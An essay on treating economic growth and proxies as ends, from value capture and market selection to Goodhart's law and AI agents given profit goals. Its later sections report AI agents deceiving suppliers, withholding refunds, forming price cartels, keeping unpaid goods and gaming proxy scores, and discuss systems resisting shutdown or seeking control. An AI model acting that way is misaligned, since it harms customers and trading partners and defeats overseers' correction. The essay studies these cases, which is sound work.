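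Nguyen thinks capture is just as common among people who still describe their values as they always did. A finance minister may sincerely say that growth is meant to improve people's lives, and then judge every budget by its effect on GDP. No one could tell from her speeches that anything had changed. This problem differs from Goodhart's law because she has stopped checking whether GDP tracks welfare, even if it still does. She could do no harm for decades if the two happened to rise together, but she would not notice when they stopped doing so.

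People can use a metric without letting it become an end by choosing it for a purpose and reviewing it from time to time. A government might aim for growth for five years, then look at health, free time and poverty before renewing the target. This would keep the advantage Simmel saw in concentrating on the means, as long as someone carried out the review.

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong. Ready-made values are clear, motivating and easy to defend to strangers. But they may fit the people who adopt them badly, because an institution needs a metric that means the same thing everywhere. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing when he looked for elegant climbs instead. A country might similarly learn that its people value long lunches more than extra output, but only if its government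 treats the value of output as an open question.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a reply to Nguyen, Neth points out that a simplified metric distorts our values by definition, so the distortion alone does not show that using the metric is bad. Proxies such as test scores and GDP let people make decisions when what they care about is too complicated to measure.

### Selection without a change of mind

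Growth can also come to dominate a society even if none of its members change their values. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. One reinvests more, so its wealth grows by 4 percent a year, while the other's grows by 3 percent. The table assumes continuous compounding.

| Year | Faster group's share of wealth | Growth of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 50 | 62 percent | 3.6 percent |
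| 100 | 73 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 200 | 88 percent | 3.9 percent |

Each group behaves exactly as it did at the start. The average in the last column has moved because one group now owns most of the wealth, not because people have become greedier.

The result depends on heirs inheriting their parents' values along with the money. If 0.5 percent of the faster group's wealth passed each year to heirs who preferred the slower group's way of life, the two groups would stay equal forever, and both would grow by 3.5 percent a year. That is about one seventh of the wealth over a 30-year generation, so it would be enough for a moderate share of heirs to reject their parents' values. A tax that moved the same amount from one group to the other would have the same effect.

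### Which traders survive

Economists have studied a similar process in financial markets. The "market selection hypothesis" holds that traders with accurate beliefs gain wealth at the expense of others, until prices reflect those traders' beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show when this is true. They begin with complete markets, in which people can buy, for any possible future event, a claim that pays out if it happens. In these markets, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive in the long run.

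In a simpler version of the model, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader i a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρ(s) × log(ρ(s) / ρᵢ(s)).

The discount factor βᵢ measures patience. A β of 0.95 means that wellbeing next year counts 95 percent as much as wellbeing now. The sum over possible events s measures how far the trader's probabilities ρᵢ(s) are from the true probabilities ρ(s). It is zero when the trader's beliefs are correct, and grows as they become less accurate. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption eventually shrinks towards zero.

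Suppose three people bet every year on a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Penalty for error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 50 percent | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 60 percent | 0.020 | −0.041 |
| Cleo | 0.98 | 70 percent | 0.087 | −0.107 |

Ben survives because he consumes less of his wealth each year than Ann, even though she is right about the coin and he is wrong. A claim that pays 1 dollar on heads will eventually trade as if heads had a 60 percent chance. Cleo is as patient as Ben, but she loses too much wealth because of her beliefs. None of the three learns, yet prices move as if they did, because prices are an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

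The index does not include what the traders enjoy. Someone who wants money for yachts does as well as someone equally patient and accurate who wants it for orphanages. But Blume and Easley's traders value only consumption. A person who also valued wealth itself would save more than patience alone would suggest, and might outlast both of the others.

The result may also fail when the economy grows too quickly. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy the trader who is in effect less averse to risk survives. Ramsey's formula, g = (r − ρ) / γ, where ρ is again the discount rate, suggests why. If the return on investment is 5 percent and everyone's discount rate is 1 percent, consumption grows by 4 percent a year for people with a γ of 1 and by 3 percent for people with a γ of 4/3. These are the two groups in the earlier example,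 and they differ only in how quickly extra consumption loses value for them. In an economy that does not grow, the return settles at the discount rate, so the formula gives zero growth for both.

Blume and Easley find that the hypothesis also fails in incomplete markets, where people cannot insure against everything. The household with an uncertain income saved 1.12 in the earlier example. If it wrongly believed that a bad year had a three-in-four chance, it would save 1.90, and next year it would be richer than a better-informed household whether the year was good or bad. With complete markets, it would bet on the bad year instead, and on average it would lose. Real people cannot insure fully against losing their jobs, so we should not expect those with the most accurate beliefs to end up with the most wealth.

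Selection can also be slow. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that traders whose beliefs are slightly wrong may keep a large share of the market for some time before they vanish. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), less rational traders may persist indefinitely, depending on how they and more rational traders affect each other and on differences in the frictions the two groups face.

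### Whether competition leaves room for other values

Bostrom applied the idea of selection to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People spend time and resources on music, humour, play and love. These may have helped our ancestors to survive or attract mates, but they may not always be an advantage. If digital minds could copy themselves, those that spent nothing on such things would multiply faster. Consciousness might disappear if unconscious machines could do the same work more efficiently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the result as "a Disneyland without children", a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit.

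Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income, and its wealth grows by 4 percent a year. The other spends a quarter of its income on music, so its wealth grows by only 3 percent a year. After 200 years, the second agent owns 12 percent of their combined wealth. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require global coordination, because any agent that stopped competing while others continued would fall behind.

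Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, replied in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He argued that an agent that wants a universe full of happy beings has the same reason to expand early as one that wants only to expand. If it is patient, it can reinvest nearly everything until it has secured its resources, then spend them on what it values. This is also why the planners who wanted wheat and tools behaved alike for nine years. Blume and Easley's result for complete markets gives Shulman some support, since patience helps traders survive in those markets and their tastes don't affect survival.

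An agent that spends a little on enjoyment might not lose much. If it spends 1 percent of its income on music, its wealth grows by 3.96 percent a year, and it still owns 48 percent of the total after 200 years. The danger Bostrom describes is greatest when the things we value take up a large share of resources, as leisure and raising children do for most people now.

Shulman's reply works only if agents can eventually stop competing. If a rival could seize everything from an agent that began to enjoy its wealth, the agent would have to keep postponing that enjoyment, as states do when they fear each other. The agents must also remember what they were waiting for. People who spent centuries treating growth as the goal might come to want it for itself, as Mill's money-lovers did with money. An artificial agent with fixed goals might avoid that, but somebody would have to give it the right goals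 at the start.

### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, welcome the outcome of this competition. They want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, and a writer called Bayeslord set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that physics favours forms of matter that are better at capturing and using energy, such as life, intelligence and civilisation. They want to follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to expand and use more energy. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, so they would accept machines as its successors.

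This comes closer to treating growth as an end than anything in Cowen or Friedman. But Verdon and Bayeslord also tell readers not to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because they expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones. This responds directly to Bostrom, although they offer little evidence for it. They would not need this response if they valued growth alone, because a growing economy of unconscious machines would be as good as any other.

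In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen names both of them among his inspirations and writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". Read literally, this makes growth a means to the good things that follow from it. He also insists that machines and markets work for people. Yet he wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Aristotle would have taken the lack of a limit as a sign that they had become ends.

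O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, who reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries, criticise the movement in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They worry most about the movement's faith in free markets to steer technology. A supporter of growth could share that worry, since competition might reward companies for neglecting safety.

A more basic problem with the argument from physics is that even if the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, it does not follow that people should help. A forest fire uses up energy much faster than a living forest, but that is no reason to start one. In 1893 the biologist Thomas Huxley made this objection to the evolutionary ethics of his day, remarking that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. Moore's complaint against Mill applies with more force here, because Mill at least started from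 what people want, whereas selection can favour things that nobody wants.

Accelerationists can reply that values which lose the competition will disappear, however good they are. This gives people who care about music or consciousness a serious reason to keep up with rivals who don't. But growth is then a means of protecting those values, and Shulman's argument suggests that these people might be able to protect them without giving up very much.

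## What happens when a system optimises an economic proxy

Shulman's reply to Bostrom depends on somebody giving artificial agents the right goals at the start. In practice, people usually give a computer system a measurable goal. This goal is often a proxy, a quantity used in place of what people want, and many proxies are economic.

### Economic measures in AI development

OpenAI's charter commits the company to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On a natural reading, this leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a sick parent. But the definition describes what a system can do and sets no goal of maximising output. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI in non-economic terms, as systems "generally smarter than humans".

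OpenAI also has a test named after GDP, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. In 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

On GDPx, a newer test, the best model completed 12 percent of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. GDPval puts all the information a model needs in the prompt, whereas one GDPx assignment requires searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover. Both tests are meant to measure valuable work, but their results give very different impressions of how much of it AI can do.

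A test becomes a target when developers train models to score well on it. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* notes that AI companies use standard tests to train and optimise their models. Other systems have an economic target from the start. Online platforms rank videos and articles by how much people click on or watch them, because attention brings in advertising revenue. Some developers have told AI agents to run a small shop at a profit.

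### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If a company promotes the people who sold most last year, it will tend to pick people who were lucky as well as skilful, and their later sales will disappoint. Promoting them may still be the best policy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out that when the measure and the goal are correlated and both follow a bell-shaped distribution, choosing the highest score is still the best way to get what one wants.

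Noise does more harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example from Arbital, five options are each worth 10 dollars and five others each lose 20 dollars. The estimates are right on average, but are typically off by 2 dollars for the good options and by 100 dollars for the bad ones. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

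Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond its observed range. For example, a bank may find that customers with larger loans bring in more profit and tell its software to lend as much as possible. The software then makes loans far larger than any in the data, and the borrowers cannot repay them.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Customers who like a magazine renew their subscriptions, so a high renewal rate is normally a sign that they like it. If the publisher makes it hard to cancel, the rate rises even though nobody likes the magazine any better.

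Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games a proxy to serve their own goals. According to a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Arbital gives the example of a rule that banks must hold reserves of 3 percent. Accountants rearrange the balance sheets to reach the figure, which then becomes a less reliable measure of whether a bank is safe.

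A system that searches more options will find more of these errors, and larger ones. This can happen without ill will, as it did with the cobra breeders, who only wanted the reward.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose a community has ten units of resources to divide between marketed goods, x, and goods that nobody measures, y, such as free time and unpaid care. The true value of a division is √x + √y, so both kinds of goods matter equally, and each extra unit of either adds less value than the last. The community tells a system to maximise x.

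| Marketed goods (the proxy) | Unmeasured goods | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy, x, rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because people begin with few marketed goods and plenty of everything else. Anyone who checked the results before the halfway point would conclude that x was an excellent measure. Past the halfway point, each extra unit of x reduces true value. Nearly two thirds of the fall comes with the last unit, when the unmeasured goods disappear.

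### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this can happen in a wide class of cases. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the objective they give a machine includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute makes people better off but uses more of the limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

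They first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its lowest level. If any free time were left, for example, the machine could raise its score by taking a little of it and using the resources to make more marketed goods, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit:

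- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the machine will eventually push utility below any level, however low. This is true no matter which attributes the objective includes or how the machine optimises.

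The result depends on the attributes sharing resources. If marketed goods and free time used different resources, the machine could maximise goods without reducing free time. When both draw on the same supply, it can keep increasing goods only by reducing free time. Each exchange is also worse than the last, because people have less use for extra goods and miss the lost time more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two of the four, such as revenue and engagement, the system raises each to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of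 about 14.

In the ten-unit example, y cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. The damage would be far worse if y were something people cannot live without, such as drinking water.

Unlike the model, an economy can increase its resources, which favours growth. If the system turned 10 units into 20 and used them all for marketed goods, true value would be √20, or 4.47, the same as the best division of 10 units gives. But starting from (1, 9), the total would have to pass 16 before using it all for marketed goods made anyone better off, and an equal division of 20 units would be worth 6.32.

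Providing some unmeasured goods also increases output. Healthy workers produce more, so a system that maximised output would look after their health, at least as long as it needed workers. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute only uses up resources.

### When a proxy is good enough

Neth agrees that maximising a proxy often ends badly, but he thinks the compactness condition doesn't explain why. The condition can hold when maximising the proxy makes people better off. It also rules out any utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

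His own condition, Actual Balance, compares possible futures with the present. It requires that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. Many people would accept this premise about free time, because they would not want a life without it, however rich they were, but they might not accept it about handmade furniture.

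Under a weaker condition, the best possible state only has to keep some unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best result but may still beat doing nothing. For example, if marketed goods (x) matter twice as much as before, true value is 2√x + √y. It starts at 5 with the division (1, 9), peaks at 7.07 with (8, 2), and is still 6.32 at (10, 0). Maximising x therefore yields 0.75 less than the best division but 1.32 more than the starting point. If working out the right weights would reduce true value by more than 0.75, using the proxy is the better choice. Maximising GDP may be the better choice for the same reason in a poor country that needs food and medicine above all.

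Whether a proxy remains useful also depends on how large its errors can be. Suppose an investor ranks 10,000 companies by reported profit margin. Honest companies almost never report margins above 40 percent, but ten companies have falsified their accounts and report 60 percent. Buying companies with margins above 20 percent works well because nearly all of them are honest, but raising the cutoff to 50 percent leaves mostly frauds.

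*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical results about this problem. If outcomes with very high true value are more common than very large errors in the proxy, strong optimisation continues to help. If very large errors are more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot tell in advance which case they are in, because that would require an exact formula for what people want. They think the harmful case is a plausible default, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

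The results cover only particular families of distributions, and the errors, whose size is unknown, could be small. The argument is a better reason for caution about strong optimisation than for predicting that every proxy will fail.

### Remedies and their costs

People could measure more of what they care about. OpenAI's newer benchmark, described by HeadTopics, tests everyday tasks that GDPval leaves out, such as finding a kindergarten or planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Its designers started from surveys of how people spend their time, asked roughly 4,000 people what help they wanted, and had about 100 users write tasks. Building such a benchmark takes much more work than counting sales, and the grading can be subjective.

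Richer measures reduce the damage but don't remove its cause. If a community divides nine units among three equally important goods, and the value of each good is the square root of the units it receives, a system that maximises only one good achieves a total value of 3. A system that counts two goods achieves 4.24, and one that counts all three achieves 5.20. Neth likewise argues that several proxies used together can all miss something that nobody can measure.

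Hard constraints forbid the system from going below some limit. In the ten-unit example, if y must be at least 5, maximising x leads to the best division. But somebody has to know that 5 is the right limit and be able to measure y to enforce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter rule, which requires the machine to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Under this rule, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But a system that starts at (1, 9) could do nothing, because x can rise only if y falls. Constraints can also have gaps. A minimum number of holidays does not stop an employer from lengthening the working day.

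Satisficing means seeking a result that is good enough instead of the highest possible score. A system told to stop at an x of 7 would achieve 4.38, so even a poor guess at the right target does little harm here. The system must be told to stop at the target, because (10, 0) also satisfies a demand for "at least 5". A system that chose at random among all the divisions with an x of at least 5 would achieve 4.22 on average. Satisficing gives up real gains when the proxy is sound, and a company that does it may lose customers to one that does not. Arbital suggests research on a similar idea, "mild optimisation", but warns that a powerful system may exploit any loophole in the definition of "mild".

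### Correcting the objective along the way

People can also change the objective as they see the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can improve things steadily if its objective always includes the things people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require. The machine must also not waste resources or change the world too much between reviews. In the ten-unit example, people who reviewed the system after every unit would notice the first small fall in value at (6, 4), and could stop it there with a value of 4.45. If it moved nine units between reviews, it would go from (1, 9) to (10, 0) before the next review.

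Neth objects that choosing the right objective each time requires people to measure everything they care about, and if they could do that they would not need a proxy. His more modest proposal, "chill optimization", requires them only to notice whether life is getting better or worse. They run the system while life improves, turn it off when life gets worse, and then look for a better proxy. This could still fail if the harm appears years later, if something else affects people's lives at the same time, or if the system resists being turned off.

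Human approval is itself a proxy. Neth observes that chatbots trained on it can become flattering and deceptive, because users like that. The people who give feedback may also not be the people the system affects. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the communities most affected by a model have the least opportunity to correct it. For instance, a delivery company's managers may control its scheduling software, while the drivers have to follow the schedules it sets.

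Finally, designers could make the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to unmeasured goods mattering as much as marketed ones, and a 50% probability to their not mattering at all. It would then maximise √x + ½√y and choose (8, 2), which has a true value of 4.24. This is much better than the result from a system that is certain only x counts, even though neither system was given the value of y. If the uncertain system can also learn from people's complaints, it may move towards (5, 5).

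Arbital warns that this protection may vanish as the system learns. Its designers must specify what the system is uncertain about, for example "whatever human brains want most". If that definition is wrong, a system that studies brains closely enough could conclude with confidence that people want heroin. It would then ignore their protests because it would no longer treat them as evidence. Designers could make the uncertainty permanent, but then the system could not learn from protests either. A system cautious enough to avoid every mistake might never act, and its owners would be tempted to switch the caution off.

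### Why profit and GDP targets have not done more damage

Companies have pursued profit for centuries and governments have pursued GDP for decades, yet people still have free time and some rivers are clean, partly because the law restricts what companies can do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who compares AI alignment to the central problem of corporate governance. Investors can give managers some rules but cannot foresee every situation. They also would not want rules for everything, because delegation works only if the agent has enough discretion, as *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes.

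Courts partly fill this gap by applying broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, to conduct that nobody foresaw. A company that finds a new way to profit from poisoning a river can lose in court even if no rule mentions its method. But a case can take years, and the threat of a penalty deters only those who have something to lose and expect to be caught.

Companies and governments also optimise slowly, and often half-heartedly. Managers leave profitable ideas untried, and some employees refuse to carry out harmful orders. In December 1952, smog from coal fires killed thousands of people in London. Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956, but coal burning could not grow very much in that time. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, which gives voters several chances to change the government. At 30 percent, it would double in less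 than three years.

Power is also divided, so no organisation controls all ten units. Customers can go to a competitor, unions can strike, and courts can overrule ministers. Markets may even restrain AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents value both profit and a proxy score, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. An agent diverts an amount b of its computing capacity to the score, up to the point where

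m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Here m is the share of profits left after expected losses, ψ (psi) measures how much the agent values the score, and b₀ affects how quickly extra diversion becomes less attractive to the agent. If ψ, b₀ and m are all 1 and another unit of useful work earns a profit of 0.25, the agent diverts 3 units. When agents everywhere divert capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If the profit from another unit rises to 0.5, the agent diverts only 1 unit.

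This restraint weakens if diversion could cause a disaster that harms all companies. Suppose the risk lowers m to 0.8 while useful work still earns 0.25. The agent then diverts 4 units, because a disaster would reduce profits but not its score. If every company checks its agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit of the extra checking.

Pinter's market protects owners from agents that give too little weight to profit, but it doesn't protect everyone else when profit itself is the faulty proxy, as when a company pollutes legally.

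A faster optimiser would most directly weaken slow correction, because more could go wrong between reviews. It would also weaken the law, because software could find loopholes within hours that legislators need years to close. A more capable optimiser could make matters worse even if it were no faster. *Governing AI Agents* cites an experimental study by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), in which more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

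Divided power depends less on speed, because many fast systems with different owners and objectives might still hold one another back. They would stop doing so if one of them gained control of most resources, or if thousands of companies relied on copies of the same model with the same flaw. Instrumental convergence gives each system a reason to seek that control. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the AI in many companies. It might divert more capacity than separate agents would, because it would account for the resulting fall in its companies' wage bill, or less, because it would also account for the disasters that diversion could cause them.

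## What AI systems did when given economic objectives

Since 2025, researchers have let AI systems run small businesses to test how the systems pursue economic goals. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They work as agents, meaning they can send emails, place orders and set prices without a person approving each step.

### Running a vending machine for profit

In *Vending-Bench*, the best-known test, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs had models manage a simulated vending machine to see whether the models could keep up a long job made of easy tasks. Performance often deteriorated over time.

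In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with 500 dollars and has one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The instruction makes profit and the bank balance the agent's primary goal and includes the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

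The score therefore counts only money. Paying a customer a 3-dollar refund lowers it by 3 dollars, unless refusing would reduce the agent's future sales. Fair dealing is a good that the score doesn't measure, like free time in the ten-unit example.

Scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged about 8,000 dollars. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly 63,000 dollars, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

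*AutoVend* (2026), which presents a similar test, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded. Andon Labs therefore also reads the agents' logs, which include their written reasoning. Its latest results are in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table shows the average balance of five models alongside their conduct, both when they ran a machine alone and when they competed.

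| Model | Average balance in dollars | Conduct in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,018 | Lied to suppliers, promised refunds it did not pay, organised a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored complaints that called for a refund, broke agreements with rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, but did not collude |
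| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers, but did not collude |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |

According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount by lying to a supplier. It said it was a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, but it was also buying from competitors.

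Over a whole year, though, the more dishonest models did not clearly earn more. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. The most useful case is Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed no sign of the deception Andon Labs had found in earlier Claude models, and that it earned much less than Opus 4.7. But most of the mistakes the paper lists have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine nearly empty, and priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices. It also paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 paid, and some of that difference could be because it didn't bluff.

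### Agreements between competing machines

In the "Arena" version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but Andon Labs scores each separately. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 arranged a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

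Models differ a good deal in how willing they are to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models over five Arena games. Claude Fable 5 was the only one to propose fixing prices, but it finished behind the other two. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is only suggestive, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

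In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful. A few quotations from very long logs can't establish that, and Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

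Breaking an agreement may also be better for customers than keeping it. The Japanese site TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 violated 11 agreements in a July 2026 test, while GPT-5.6 Sol violated two and a model called Kimi K3 violated one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. This was dishonest, but competition is supposed to produce low prices. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. That was worse for customers, because it would have let one seller control prices across the whole location.

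### A real shop that sold at a loss

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already given a model a similar job in the real world in 2025, when they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They told it to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instruction Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

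Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes (small, very heavy blocks of metal) at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Anthropic then tried newer models with better tools and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that the agents were still too friendly and people could still manipulate them. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, Claude started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

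The largest of these experiments is a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs opened in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent named Luna, which also runs on Claude, 100,000 dollars, a credit card and two human employees. Rent alone, at 7,500 dollars a month, would use up the money in a little over 13 months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account that the shop was losing money fast by September. Backlund and Petersson say they opened it to learn what such an agent can handle, rather than to make money from retail.

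These cases suggest that a profit goal alone is not enough to make a model ruthless. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may make them more likely to give a discount to a customer who asks. But the real shops differ from the simulations in several ways at once. Claudius began as an older and less capable model, its instruction was milder, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing it. Nobody has run the model that organised the cartel in the same office with the same customers.

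### Pricing agents that never spoke to each other

The vending agents agreed on prices by email. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* whether agents would set high prices without communicating.

An example shows why they might. Two stalls sell similar drinks that cost 1 dollar each to make. A stall that charges p dollars while its rival charges r dollars sells 10 − 2p + r drinks a day.

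| Prices | First stall's daily profit | Second stall's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| Both charge 5.50 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| First charges 4.38, second charges 5.50 | 22.78 | 15.19 |

If each stall does the best it can given the other's price, both end up charging 4 dollars. Both would earn more at 5.50, but each could then gain about 2.50 a day by undercutting the other. If the rival then goes back to 4 dollars for good, the stall that cut its price first soon loses more than it gained. Two sellers who expect such a price war can therefore keep charging 5.50 without discussing it, and their customers pay 37.5 percent more than they would at 4 dollars.

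Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a market of this kind for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own profits and leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices and profits soon rose above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. One version reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, while another told them to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but higher under the second. Neither instruction would look suspicious to a shop owner or to an official investigating the shop. Further tests suggested that the agents' concern about price wars contributed to the higher prices.

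Earlier pricing programs could do this too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that in 2020 Calvano and colleagues found high prices among programs that learn by trial and error. Those programs often needed long training in one market, and competitors could exploit them. A language model doesn't need that training, so a small business could use one immediately.

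In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell instead of what price to charge, and they divided the market between themselves. This supports the general finding but does not replicate it, since the agents faced a different decision. All of these markets are also much simpler than real ones. The main experiment has two sellers and no newcomer can undercut them, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

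### Training a model to win an audience

In the studies so far, researchers gave instructions to models that were already trained. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates, and social media posts about the news. Another language model simulated the audience and picked the versions it preferred, and El and Zou trained the two models on those versions.

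| Target | Gain on the target | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 percent | 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9 percent | 22.3 percent more disinformation, 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement | 7.5 percent | 188.6 percent more disinformation, 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Content got worse even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou rewarded only the audience's approval, so a small exaggeration that wins approval will appear more often after each round of training. This is the clearest experimental case of Goodhart's law here, because El and Zou measured both the target and the harm before and after training.

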